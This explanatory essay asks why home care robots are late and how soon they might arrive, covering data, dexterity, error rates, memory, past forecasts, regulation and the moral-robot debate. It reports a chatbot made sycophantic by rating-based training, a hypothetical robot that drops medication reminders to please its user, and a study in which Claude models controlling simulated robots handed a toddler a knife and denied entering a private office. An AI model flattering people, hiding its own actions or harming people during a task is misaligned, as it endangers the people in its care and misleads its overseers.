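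According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang think the approach behind chatbots will produce robot butlers within a few years. That would require either a great many working robots or a good substitute for robot data.

Simulation is one substitute. Goldberg accepts that it works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in the object's shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass.

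The doors in *MolmoB0T* show that training in simulation can transfer to some real objects. But the LocoManiLab experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that computer-generated demonstrations can't yet replace human ones. One model succeeded 82% of the time after training on human demonstrations, but only 37% after training on synthetic movements. Adding two kinds of generated data to the human demonstrations lowered its success rate to 46%, but lowered another model's only from 89% to 85%. The team did not balance the amounts from each source, so a better mixture might have helped.

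Video of people is another substitute. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he thinks recovering exact three-dimensional movements from flat images is extremely difficult. Robots may need less exact movements than he assumed. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robot models become able to learn from human video as they scale up, and Figure's model succeeded far more often in unfamiliar homes when it had first trained on human behaviour.

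Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and let them collect data as they go. To make them reliable enough to sell, he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, in which people can test and repair each part separately. His company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years this way by sorting packages. This is harder in homes, because robots need data from homes to become useful, but families won't keep a robot that isn't useful yet. Remotely operated robots such as NEO could solve this problem, since their operators' movements provide the kind of data that is missing, though families would be paying to have their homes recorded.

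### Why video may not teach a robot to do up a button

Even 100,000 years of video would not record the signals from the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with numb fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

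Supporters of learning from video point out that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and language. Brooks answers that engineers first had to put those data into a suitable form. For example, speech software often splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from work on telephones. People have long known how to record and replay sound but have no comparable way to record and replay touch. Brooks also suspects that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. Most robot models go directly from what the sensors detect to the next movement, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

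The woman with numb fingers did eventually light the match, though. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, but this suggests that a robot given enough time could do some fiddly jobs with poor touch. Brooks agrees that robots can fold towels without touch sensing. His colleague Benjie Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of harder tasks, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence reported in a post called "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks. It had to fine-tune its model to do so, so the result is better evidence of what robot hands can manage than of whether they can do it without that extra training.

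Companies have also started to give robots a sense of touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with touch sensors and cameras in its palms that can pick out individual pills and dispense precise amounts from a syringe. If it works as the company claims, a robot could soon put the right two tablets on the man's tray. Figure credits the new abilities partly to the sensors, which suggests that Brooks was right about touch.

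Helping the man into his cardigan is much harder than picking up a pill, because he moves, his skin is fragile, and the robot can't see the sleeve's lining. More data could probably teach a robot to do this, but somebody first has to invent a durable sensor that collects the right data. A robot that could button a stranger's cardigan in poor light without pinching him would be a convincing sign of progress.

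### How small errors add up

As with the ten dishes earlier, a robot can be good at every part of a chore and still often fail to finish it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chore has 20 independent steps and the robot never retries:

at 99% per step: 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

at 95% per step: 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Multiplying success rates is only a rough guide, because real steps affect each other. In LocoManiLab, π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time at single skills it had trained on and 51% of the time at jobs that combined two to four skills. Multiplication predicts 71% for two skills and about 50% for four, so the model did about as badly as if every job had needed four. One possible reason is that a robot can reach a cupboard but stop where it can't grasp the handle. However, the best model managed 85% on single skills and 75% on the combined jobs, slightly better than multiplication predicts even for two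 skills, so practising whole sequences can evidently help.

Robots can also notice a failure and try again. Suppose the robot with 95% reliability spots nine in ten of its failed steps and gets one more attempt at each:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 99.3% per step

The robot would now finish the 20-step chore about 86% of the time instead of 36%, with no improvement in its hands. Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, built a supervising program of this kind, which divides a request into smaller goals, gives them to an existing robot model, checks the results and recovers from failures. Without new training, it raised a real robot's success rate from near zero to over 90% on tasks where the main difficulty was reasoning.

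But some mistakes are impossible to undo, such as dropping a man or telling his daughter a secret. Suppose a robot makes 200 consequential choices a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. These inputs are again only illustrative:

200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73 errors a year

A home robot that made 200 choices a day and got 99.9% of them right would make 73 errors a year. Most of these might be harmless, such as a reminder that is too loud. But if 10,000 homes had robots like this, the robots would make 2,000 errors a day in total, and some would be serious. To average fewer than one error in ten years, a robot would have to get fewer than one choice in 730,000 wrong.

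Checking each choice before the robot acts would help. A checker that caught 90% of the errors would reduce 73 a year to about seven. Three such checkers would reduce them to one every 14 years, provided that each caught 90% of the errors the others missed. That is a big assumption, because three models trained on the same websites might all mistake the man's heart tablets for vitamins.

Goldberg's package-sorting robots show how hard it is to remove the last errors, even in a narrow job. They have handled over 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about one every seven seconds, but each robot still drops a package a few times an hour. If "a few" means three, they drop roughly one package in 170. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence, whose robots pack orders, has seen clear improvements with every new model. The customer still employs people to step in remotely, and says the latest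 model makes their work less tiring.

More data should continue to remove common errors, but it is an inefficient way to remove rare ones. If errors in these choices fell with data only as fast as failures did in the Xiaomi extrapolation, going from one error in 1,000 to one in 730,000 would take billions of times as much data. Better checking, safer bodies and software that can detect when its output is unreliable seem more promising.

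A company could test whether it had reached that rate. By the rule used earlier for injuries, it would need about 2.2 million choices in a row without an error, which 30 robots would make in a year. The company would have to keep the software unchanged for that year, and someone would have to judge which choices were errors.

### Learning morals from people who disagree

Package sorters have a clear definition of a mistake, but people can disagree about what a home robot should do. Suppose 60 out of 100 people think the robot should tell the daughter about the refused tablets, and 40 think it shouldn't. Engineers then reward a model each time its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person from the group. A model that answers "tell her" 60% of the time, in line with the group, earns the reward in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of cases. A model that always answers "tell her" earns it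 in 60%. Training therefore favours always giving the majority's answer, even though the group was split. This may be one reason why the language models described earlier missed much of the variety in human views on divisive cases.

Asking a million people instead of 100 would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't settle what the robot should do. Engineers could instead train the model to report how opinion is divided, then leave the decision to an agreed procedure. For example, the robot could follow the man's wishes about what to tell the daughter unless his life is in danger. Hospital staff who disagree about ethics already follow the same confidentiality rules. Solving this part of the problem may depend more on deciding who is in charge than on developing a new kind of AI.

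Grave cases pose a different problem because they are rare. If a confused person with chest pain begged the robot not to call an ambulance on one evening in 100,000, a fleet of 10,000 robots would record about 36 such evenings a year. If engineers judged the robots by average performance, the robots could get this case wrong every time with almost no effect on their scores.

Written sources help to fill this gap, because people write far more about agonising decisions than about everyday life. Novels, court judgments and medical textbooks contain many such decisions. Engineers can also invent extra cases and give them more weight in training, but a robot would still have to recognise a grave case when one arose.

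A model can also learn to win approval instead of doing what is right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Similarly, the man might be pleased when the robot doesn't mention his tablets. A robot that learned from his reactions would soon stop reminding him, and he would rate it highly until he became ill.

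When raters tend to make the same mistake, training a model on more of their ratings would make the problem worse. Companies can use raters who see what happened later, or written principles that people can inspect, but raters can judge only what they notice. Researchers still lack a dependable way to train a system on questions that its judges often get wrong. Testers could check whether a model had overcome this limit by using cases where the popular answer is wrong for a reason most raters overlook. A model that had overcome it would give the better answer and keep to it even when the user was annoyed.

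### Which facts matter?

A robot has to pick out the facts that matter before it can weigh any reasons. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in logic needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. Moving a tray doesn't alter the wallpaper, for example, but somebody would have to include that fact in the program, along with countless similar ones. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how anyone can tell what is relevant without first considering everything.

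If a man asks a home robot to keep his secret, the phone on the table doesn't matter unless his daughter is still on the line. Forty details like that, each of which could matter or not, would make over a trillion combinations.

Language models have made the puzzle look much less hopeless. They were trained on so many accounts of secrets and phones that one might well suggest checking whether the call has ended. But whoever writes a description has already picked out the relevant facts.

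In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates don't apply to an ordinary day. But the experiments came from a programme run by Anthropic, which makes the models and had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

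Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision wouldn't prevent this kind of dishonesty, though it might stop a robot from handing over a knife.

More recordings from homes would probably help robots notice common dangers, but they may help less with facts that matter only in unusual combinations, like the open phone line. The gap between results on text tests and robot tests is a useful measure of progress. If that gap disappeared even in scenes where testers had hidden the one important fact among a hundred unimportant ones, the frame problem would no longer be a good reason for a late forecast.

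### Remembering one household

A new carer soon learns that the man she looks after likes his tea before his tablets and that the Thursday visitor is his brother, and she remembers her promise not to mention his dizzy spells. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning like this without losing earlier skills. Neural networks are bad at it because they store everything they learn in the same set of adjustable numbers. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding one, then sums that involved adding two. As it learned the second set, it forgot how to do most of the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

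Companies can avoid the problem by retraining a model on old and new data together, but this is slow and happens far from the man's flat. *Physical AI* explains that today's robots are competent only within the range their makers anticipated, and that a new demand typically requires new data, retraining or redesign. It also counts every demonstration and manual adjustment as part of the effort of adapting to a new task.

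Teaching a robot by demonstration would take a family a lot of work, and a daughter who visits at weekends isn't going to give it a hundred demonstrations of how to open the bathroom cabinet. In LocoManiLab, one model's average success at single skills rose from 33% with 10 demonstrations of each task to 70% with 50. Nguyen and colleagues gave their models 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, and the models got between 13% and 23% of the way through on average.

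The robot could instead keep written notes without changing its neural network. A language model can read "his brother comes on Thursdays" and act on it immediately, and the man can have a note deleted if he regrets telling the robot something. The robot can also store what it learns about places in maps. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics said that many robot models remember too little for jobs that span several rooms. His team used 3D scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data to train a robot that keeps a map of the home available as it works. He said this helped it combine navigation with handling objects in homes it had not seen before.

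Researchers are beginning to test memory directly. In one task from *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a robot puts sugar in one of two cups and later has to choose the cup it sweetened. The right answer depends on what the robot did earlier, so it can't succeed reliably by learning which cup is usually correct.

Keeping track of a promise is harder for a robot than keeping track of a cup. Suppose the robot has noted that it must not tell the daughter that her father refused his tablets, and a month later she asks whether he has seemed unsteady. Her question doesn't mention tablets, but an honest answer could reveal the secret. The robot has to find the right note among thousands and recognize why it matters, which is another case of the frame problem.

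Notes are also a poor way to store physical skill. A note that a man leans to the left is useful, but a carer who has helped him up 50 times has also learned how hard to push and when. To learn this, a robot would probably have to change its neural network or use some new method of adapting quickly. It would then differ slightly from the robot its maker tested. After a year in 10,000 homes, there would be 10,000 slightly different robots, and some might have learned to stop giving reminders to people who frown at them.

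A robot can learn what households have in common from more data collected in many homes, but that data can't include a promise that the man the robot looks after hasn't made yet. This limit would be gone if a robot could spend six months in his flat, get better at looking after him, keep the promises it made in its first week, and still pass its original safety tests, without anyone at the company retraining it.

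## Why have home robots arrived later than predicted?

Several well-known forecasts of household robots have passed their dates, and most were far too early. Forecasters tended to rely on progress in computers and networks, but home robots also needed capable hands, willing buyers and people to repair them. More recently, experts have underestimated how fast AI software would improve. A home robot combines hardware and software, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each of these past errors.

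### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In April 2006, South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication predicted that every household in the country would have a robot between 2015 and 2020, according to *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (Onishi, 2006). Oh Sang-rok, who managed the ministry's robot project, said his personal goal was 2010. In July, *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (UPI, 2006) gave the ministry's target as 2020. The following January, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, gave the ministry's target as 2013 in *A Robot in Every Home* (2007).

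The robots were fairly modest machines that would move on wheels, clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. Engineers planned to run most of the software over the internet, which would keep the price between $1,000 and $2,000. The ministry put three types of robot in 64 randomly chosen households in late 2005, and Oh said the results were mixed. Kim Mun-sang, who directed a centre with about 500 scientists, thought networked robots still needed a "killer app" and that conditions would not be right for another five to ten years.

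In 2008 the government merged the ministry into another one, and the project stopped. 이 and 신 interviewed Oh in 2019 for *로봇역사문화연구 (2): 네트워크 기반 지능형 서비스 로봇 사업*. He regretted the merger, which came before his team had finished the technology or properly tried to create a market. He also said that Pepper, a humanoid that the Japanese company SoftBank launched some years later, followed exactly the model his project had planned. Pepper failed too, which is rough evidence that the project might have failed even without the merger.

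In 2021, a Korean software group still described one robot per household as a future goal (The Asia Business Daily's *Hancom "Popularizing Home Robots... Opening the Era of 1 Robot per Household"*). In September 2025, a Seoul district was giving older residents Hyodol robots, talking dolls that remind people to take their medicine, and Samsung's construction division was testing another companion robot in people's flats (The Korea Times' *Competition heats up to attract elderly users in AI robot market* (2025)). Robot vacuum cleaners could count as home robots under a broad definition, and they were already popular wedding presents in South Korea in 2006, but even they never reached every home.

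Gates gave no date of his own. He wrote that robotic devices could become "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives", but that nobody could be certain when, or even if, the industry would take off. An illustration in his article shows robots cleaning floors, mowing the lawn, folding laundry, and bringing food and medicine to a bedridden mother while her child checks on them from an office computer. Companies have since sold millions of floor-cleaning and lawn-mowing robots. Gates was also right that most home robots would be specialised devices that looked nothing like people.

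Gates was less successful in explaining what was missing. He compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the 1970s and thought it needed shared software tools, as computers had needed Microsoft's BASIC. His article quotes a colleague's report that the hardware was "mostly there". Remotely operated robots partly support this view, since people can use them to do chores that the robots' own software can't. But the experiments with numb fingers suggest that robot hands also needed much improvement. By 2008 Gates was telling Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008) that cleaning an apartment was "really a tough problem" and that moving patients was very hard. He said he wouldn't change anything in the article, which had never promised quick results.

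The boldest of the expired forecasts appeared in *Human-like Robots in Homes by mid-2020s, experts say* (Pelletier, 2012). It reported that the roboticist Hans Moravec believed people would create humanoids by the mid-2020s that could reason, express compassion and love, and eagerly do housework. Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* gave a slower timetable, with robots roughly as intelligent as a mouse around 2020 and capable of human-like reasoning around 2040, so the mid-2020s date in the headline may come largely from Pelletier's retelling.

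The 2012 forecast failed as a whole, but parts of it came true. By the mid-2020s, chatbots could reason in text and write sympathetic messages that people rated above those written by humans, but no robot could reliably find and fetch things in an unfamiliar house. An earlier forecast in The Christian Science Monitor also came only partly true. It suggested around 2004 that a friendly, human-like robot might be tidying homes and cleaning up after the dog "in a decade or so".

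### Companion robots that failed

SoftBank advertised its Pepper robot as able to read people's emotions. When sales to Japanese households began in June 2015, the first 1,000 sold out within a minute. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had made about 27,000 in all and had stopped production in 2020 because demand was weak. Pepper's fast early sales are another reason to be careful about treating orders for 1X's NEO as a sign of lasting demand.

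Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed Jibo, a tabletop robot that turned towards people, recognised family members and told jokes. Backers pledged over $3 million in 2014, but the robot did not reach them until late 2017, when it sold for $899. By then Amazon had launched its Echo speaker, which answered questions, played music and cost far less. Jibo's company ran out of money in 2018. The next year, the robots thanked their owners and announced that the servers would soon shut down.

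Moxie was a robot for children aged about five to ten, made by the US company Embodied. It used language models, so it could talk far better than Pepper. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to explain to their children that their robot friend might stop talking. Embodied then released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

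None of the three robots could pick up household objects, so once the novelty wore off, they offered owners only company, and a phone or a speaker offered some of that for less. Moxie's failure also suggests that better conversation isn't enough to support a business. Moxie lacked investment, but some of its young users were plainly attached to it. If the company behind his robot failed too, the man in the armchair would lose both a confidant and help with his tablets on the same day.

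### Are AI forecasts usually too early?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked for a long time. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data are therefore a reason to distrust dates 20 years away, but not to ignore experts.

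Most of those 95 dates hadn't passed, so the paper gave little evidence of their accuracy. A better test is a 2016 survey in which AI researchers forecast when machines would match people at particular tasks, published by Grace and colleagues as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median researcher expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Robots still fold more slowly than people. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90.

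So in the same survey, researchers were too optimistic about laundry and about 25 years too pessimistic about mathematics. Only a few dozen people answered each question, but later forecasts also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. AI researchers have noticed that they were too pessimistic, and between the 2022 and 2023 editions of Grace's survey, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

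Past forecasts about laundry are a guide to how soon robots will handle objects well, and past forecasts about mathematics are a guide to progress in reasoning that a computer can check. It is harder to say which record applies to moral judgement and emotional ability. Both are mostly software, and language models improved at written moral and emotional tasks much faster than people expected, but computers can't check the answers as they can in mathematics.

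The closest precedent for a complete home robot is probably the driverless car, which also combines learned software with a heavy body near fragile people. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who could get a driving licence in four and a half years, would never need one. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, but 16-year-olds still take driving tests. If home robots follow that pattern, a ten-year forecast would be too early but not foolish, and some places would get home robots long before others.

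### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions by jumping between four kinds of change. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. After that, researchers may find a major improvement every six months or so, which makes progress look faster than it was. Hype has no fixed length but can appear within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but soon afterward the advertisements were everywhere.

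Deployment at scale comes third. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though copying it costs nothing, and Brooks thinks hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy comes last, and he says this has always taken over fifty years of continuous large-scale use.

Brooks's main example of slow hardware is also the driverless car. In 1987 he first heard a talk about one that drove on a German motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxi. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the city's cars. A Waymo dropped him in the wrong place the night before he wrote his essay, and over 20 minutes with customer support didn't help.

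Brooks's own work provides a second example. In 1985, he and a team in Toulouse each independently published a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises somewhere it has already been. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks says the idea took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Home robots now rely on methods like this to find rooms such as the bathroom.

A commenter on the first essay suggested that generative AI might have shortened these cycles to about ten years. Brooks replied that people in all his examples had also believed that their time was different. This is a fair warning, but he chose the examples, and some products have spread faster. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 more than half of American adults had a smartphone. Brooks could answer that this cycle took 19 years, because IBM had sold a phone with a touchscreen and e-mail in 1994,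 so the length of a cycle depends heavily on which product is counted as its start.

Supporters of a shorter cycle can also cite software updates and investment. A robot that could only tidy when it was sold might learn to cook two years later, without its owner having to buy a new one. That works only if its hands are good enough for cooking, and the maker would have to retest the robot after each update before trusting it near a frail person. Investment can build factories and pay for data, but it is less useful for finding out which faults appear in a robot's fifth year of use.

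Brooks's third scale affects the date of wide use far more than the date of the first product. If a reliable household robot goes on sale in 2032, the year of the Metaculus forecast, a family with enough money could buy one that year. Half of households might have one by 2038 if it spreads like the iPhone did, or in 2052 if it takes twenty years to spread.

### What remains after a robot works

A company with a working robot must still show that it is safe. The main international standard for robots in people's homes is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. To meet it, makers have to identify the hazards, reduce them and check the result. Panasonic met the standard in its first year with Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair. The bed doesn't have to lift the person, and a narrow machine like this is much easier to certify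 than a humanoid.

Robots that balance need different safety rules because the usual safety measure is an emergency stop that cuts the power. This leaves a wheeled robot standing still, but a humanoid falls over and may land on the person who pressed the button. Engineers are preparing a standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, but it is for industrial robots. Makers of home humanoids would still need rules that cover children, pets and people who are unsteady on their feet.

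New European laws will apply in stages. In July 2026, the EU postponed the two AI Act dates, which had been August 2026 and August 2027.

| EU law | Applies from | Possible effect on a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products sold after that date | Makers are liable for defective software, including AI, even without negligence |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Outside assessors must check certain safety functions that use machine learning |
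| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Extra duties for systems that infer emotions from faces or voices |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Extra duties for some AI that keeps a product safe |

The Machinery Regulation may require makers of robots like those running π0.5, which rely on a learned network to avoid collisions, to have an outside body approve that network. The regulation also comes close to requiring functional emotional ability, because it says that machines with self-evolving behaviour should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately in words and gestures and explain what they are about to do and why.

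The AI Act gives companies a slight incentive in the opposite direction. Its definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A robot that inferred the man's sadness from his wet eyes would face the extra duties, but one that used only the meaning of his words might not. A cautious company could therefore leave out the ability to read non-verbal cues, which AI has demonstrated less than the ability to recognise emotion in words.

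China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft from its internet regulator covered products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. That description would cover a care robot's conversation but not its lifting and washing, although the draft did not single out robots. The draft also barred services from imitating an older user's relatives, so a robot could not calm a woman with dementia by pretending to be her husband.

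Liability is difficult to assign because several parties can contribute to one mistake. If the man misses a dose that is dangerous to skip, the cause might lie with the robot's maker, the supplier of its language model, a remote operator, or the daughter who changed its settings. The new EU directive lets a court presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This helps the injured person and gives the maker a reason to wait for better evidence before selling. A separate proposal on AI liability would have gone further, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

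Privacy concerns may put off buyers regardless of the law. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers hired to label training data had shared pictures on social media from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet. A care robot would record much more than a vacuum cleaner, from a greater height and in rooms where people undress.

Price is less of an obstacle than it looks. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years and needs $2,000 of maintenance a year would cost $6,000 a year, or about $16 a day, which is less than the cost of half an hour with a carer at $35 an hour. Breakdowns are a harder problem. If a robot fails twice a year and each repair takes five days, someone who relies on it to get out of bed needs other help for ten days a year. Makers can also go bankrupt or stop repairing their robots. Sony stopped repairing its original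 AIBO robot dogs in 2014, and some owners held funerals for them at a Buddhist temple. iRobot, the vacuum company that Brooks co-founded, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

None of these rules explains why the earlier forecasts failed. Regulators did not stop Jibo, and the Korean ministry was the robots' main sponsor. Law and repair will mostly delay future robots.

### The case against selling moral robots

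Society could also decide it doesn't want robots to make moral decisions. In 2018, the philosophers of technology van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills (*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*). They would let academic research continue, but they think machine ethicists have not yet given a good reason to sell such robots.

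Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's central point is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog works among frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. If a machine might hurt someone, its makers can add safety features or restrict where people use it, as they do with lawnmowers and chainsaws. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to argue that robots need morals because robots are unpredictable, and then promise that morals will make the public trust them.

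Some doubt that designers know what a good robot would do. If an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it might harm his health, but refusing would restrict his freedom. And if robots turned out to be better at such choices, people who relied on them might lose the ability to make those choices themselves.

On this view, the armchair robot should bring the tablets, notice that the man has refused them, and put him through to a nurse. That seems practical. If 10,000 homes each needed one ten-minute call a day, about 210 people working eight-hour shifts could answer the calls, provided they were evenly spread.

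Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety isn't always enough. Doing nothing may allow harm, one person's safety may compete with another's, or safety may conflict with another value. Their example of the last is a patient who refuses medicine, since a robot designed only for safety would keep trying to make him take it. They would give a robot moral judgement only where passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. As for the wine, they think a relative would usually fetch it, and they see no reason why a robot that can't consider the question would do better.

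They also doubt that restricting the robot's surroundings will work. Robbins has since suggested enclosing AI systems so that nothing unexpected reaches them, the way a dishwasher encloses the dishes. A home care robot can't be enclosed like this, because it has to work around the person it looks after, who will sometimes do unexpected things.

Two more replies come from the collection by Poulsen and colleagues. Adam Poulsen says moral robots are not inevitable but will become necessary in healthcare because there are too few carers. Fabio Fossa raises a more awkward problem for supporters of a moratorium, which is that fully automating a job that requires moral judgement from a person leaves that judgement to the machine, whether or not anybody calls it a moral agent.

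A robot sitting with a frail man at night could call a nurse to deal with most refusals, and her duty of confidentiality might protect his secret from his daughter. But he may not want a nurse to know either, and calling her against his wishes is already a moral decision. Even if the robot only ever makes calls, it needs some way to judge when his health matters more than his privacy.

A moratorium would delay the sale of explicit moral agents but would not affect laboratory demonstrations. It might bring forward the sale of ordinary household robots, because their makers could stop working on moral reasoning, the hardest part. It might also change how robots are advertised more than it delays their sale. The proposal covers robots marketed as reasoning about ethics, so a company could still sell a robot whose language model weighs the man's refusal every evening if its advertisements didn't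 mention ethics.
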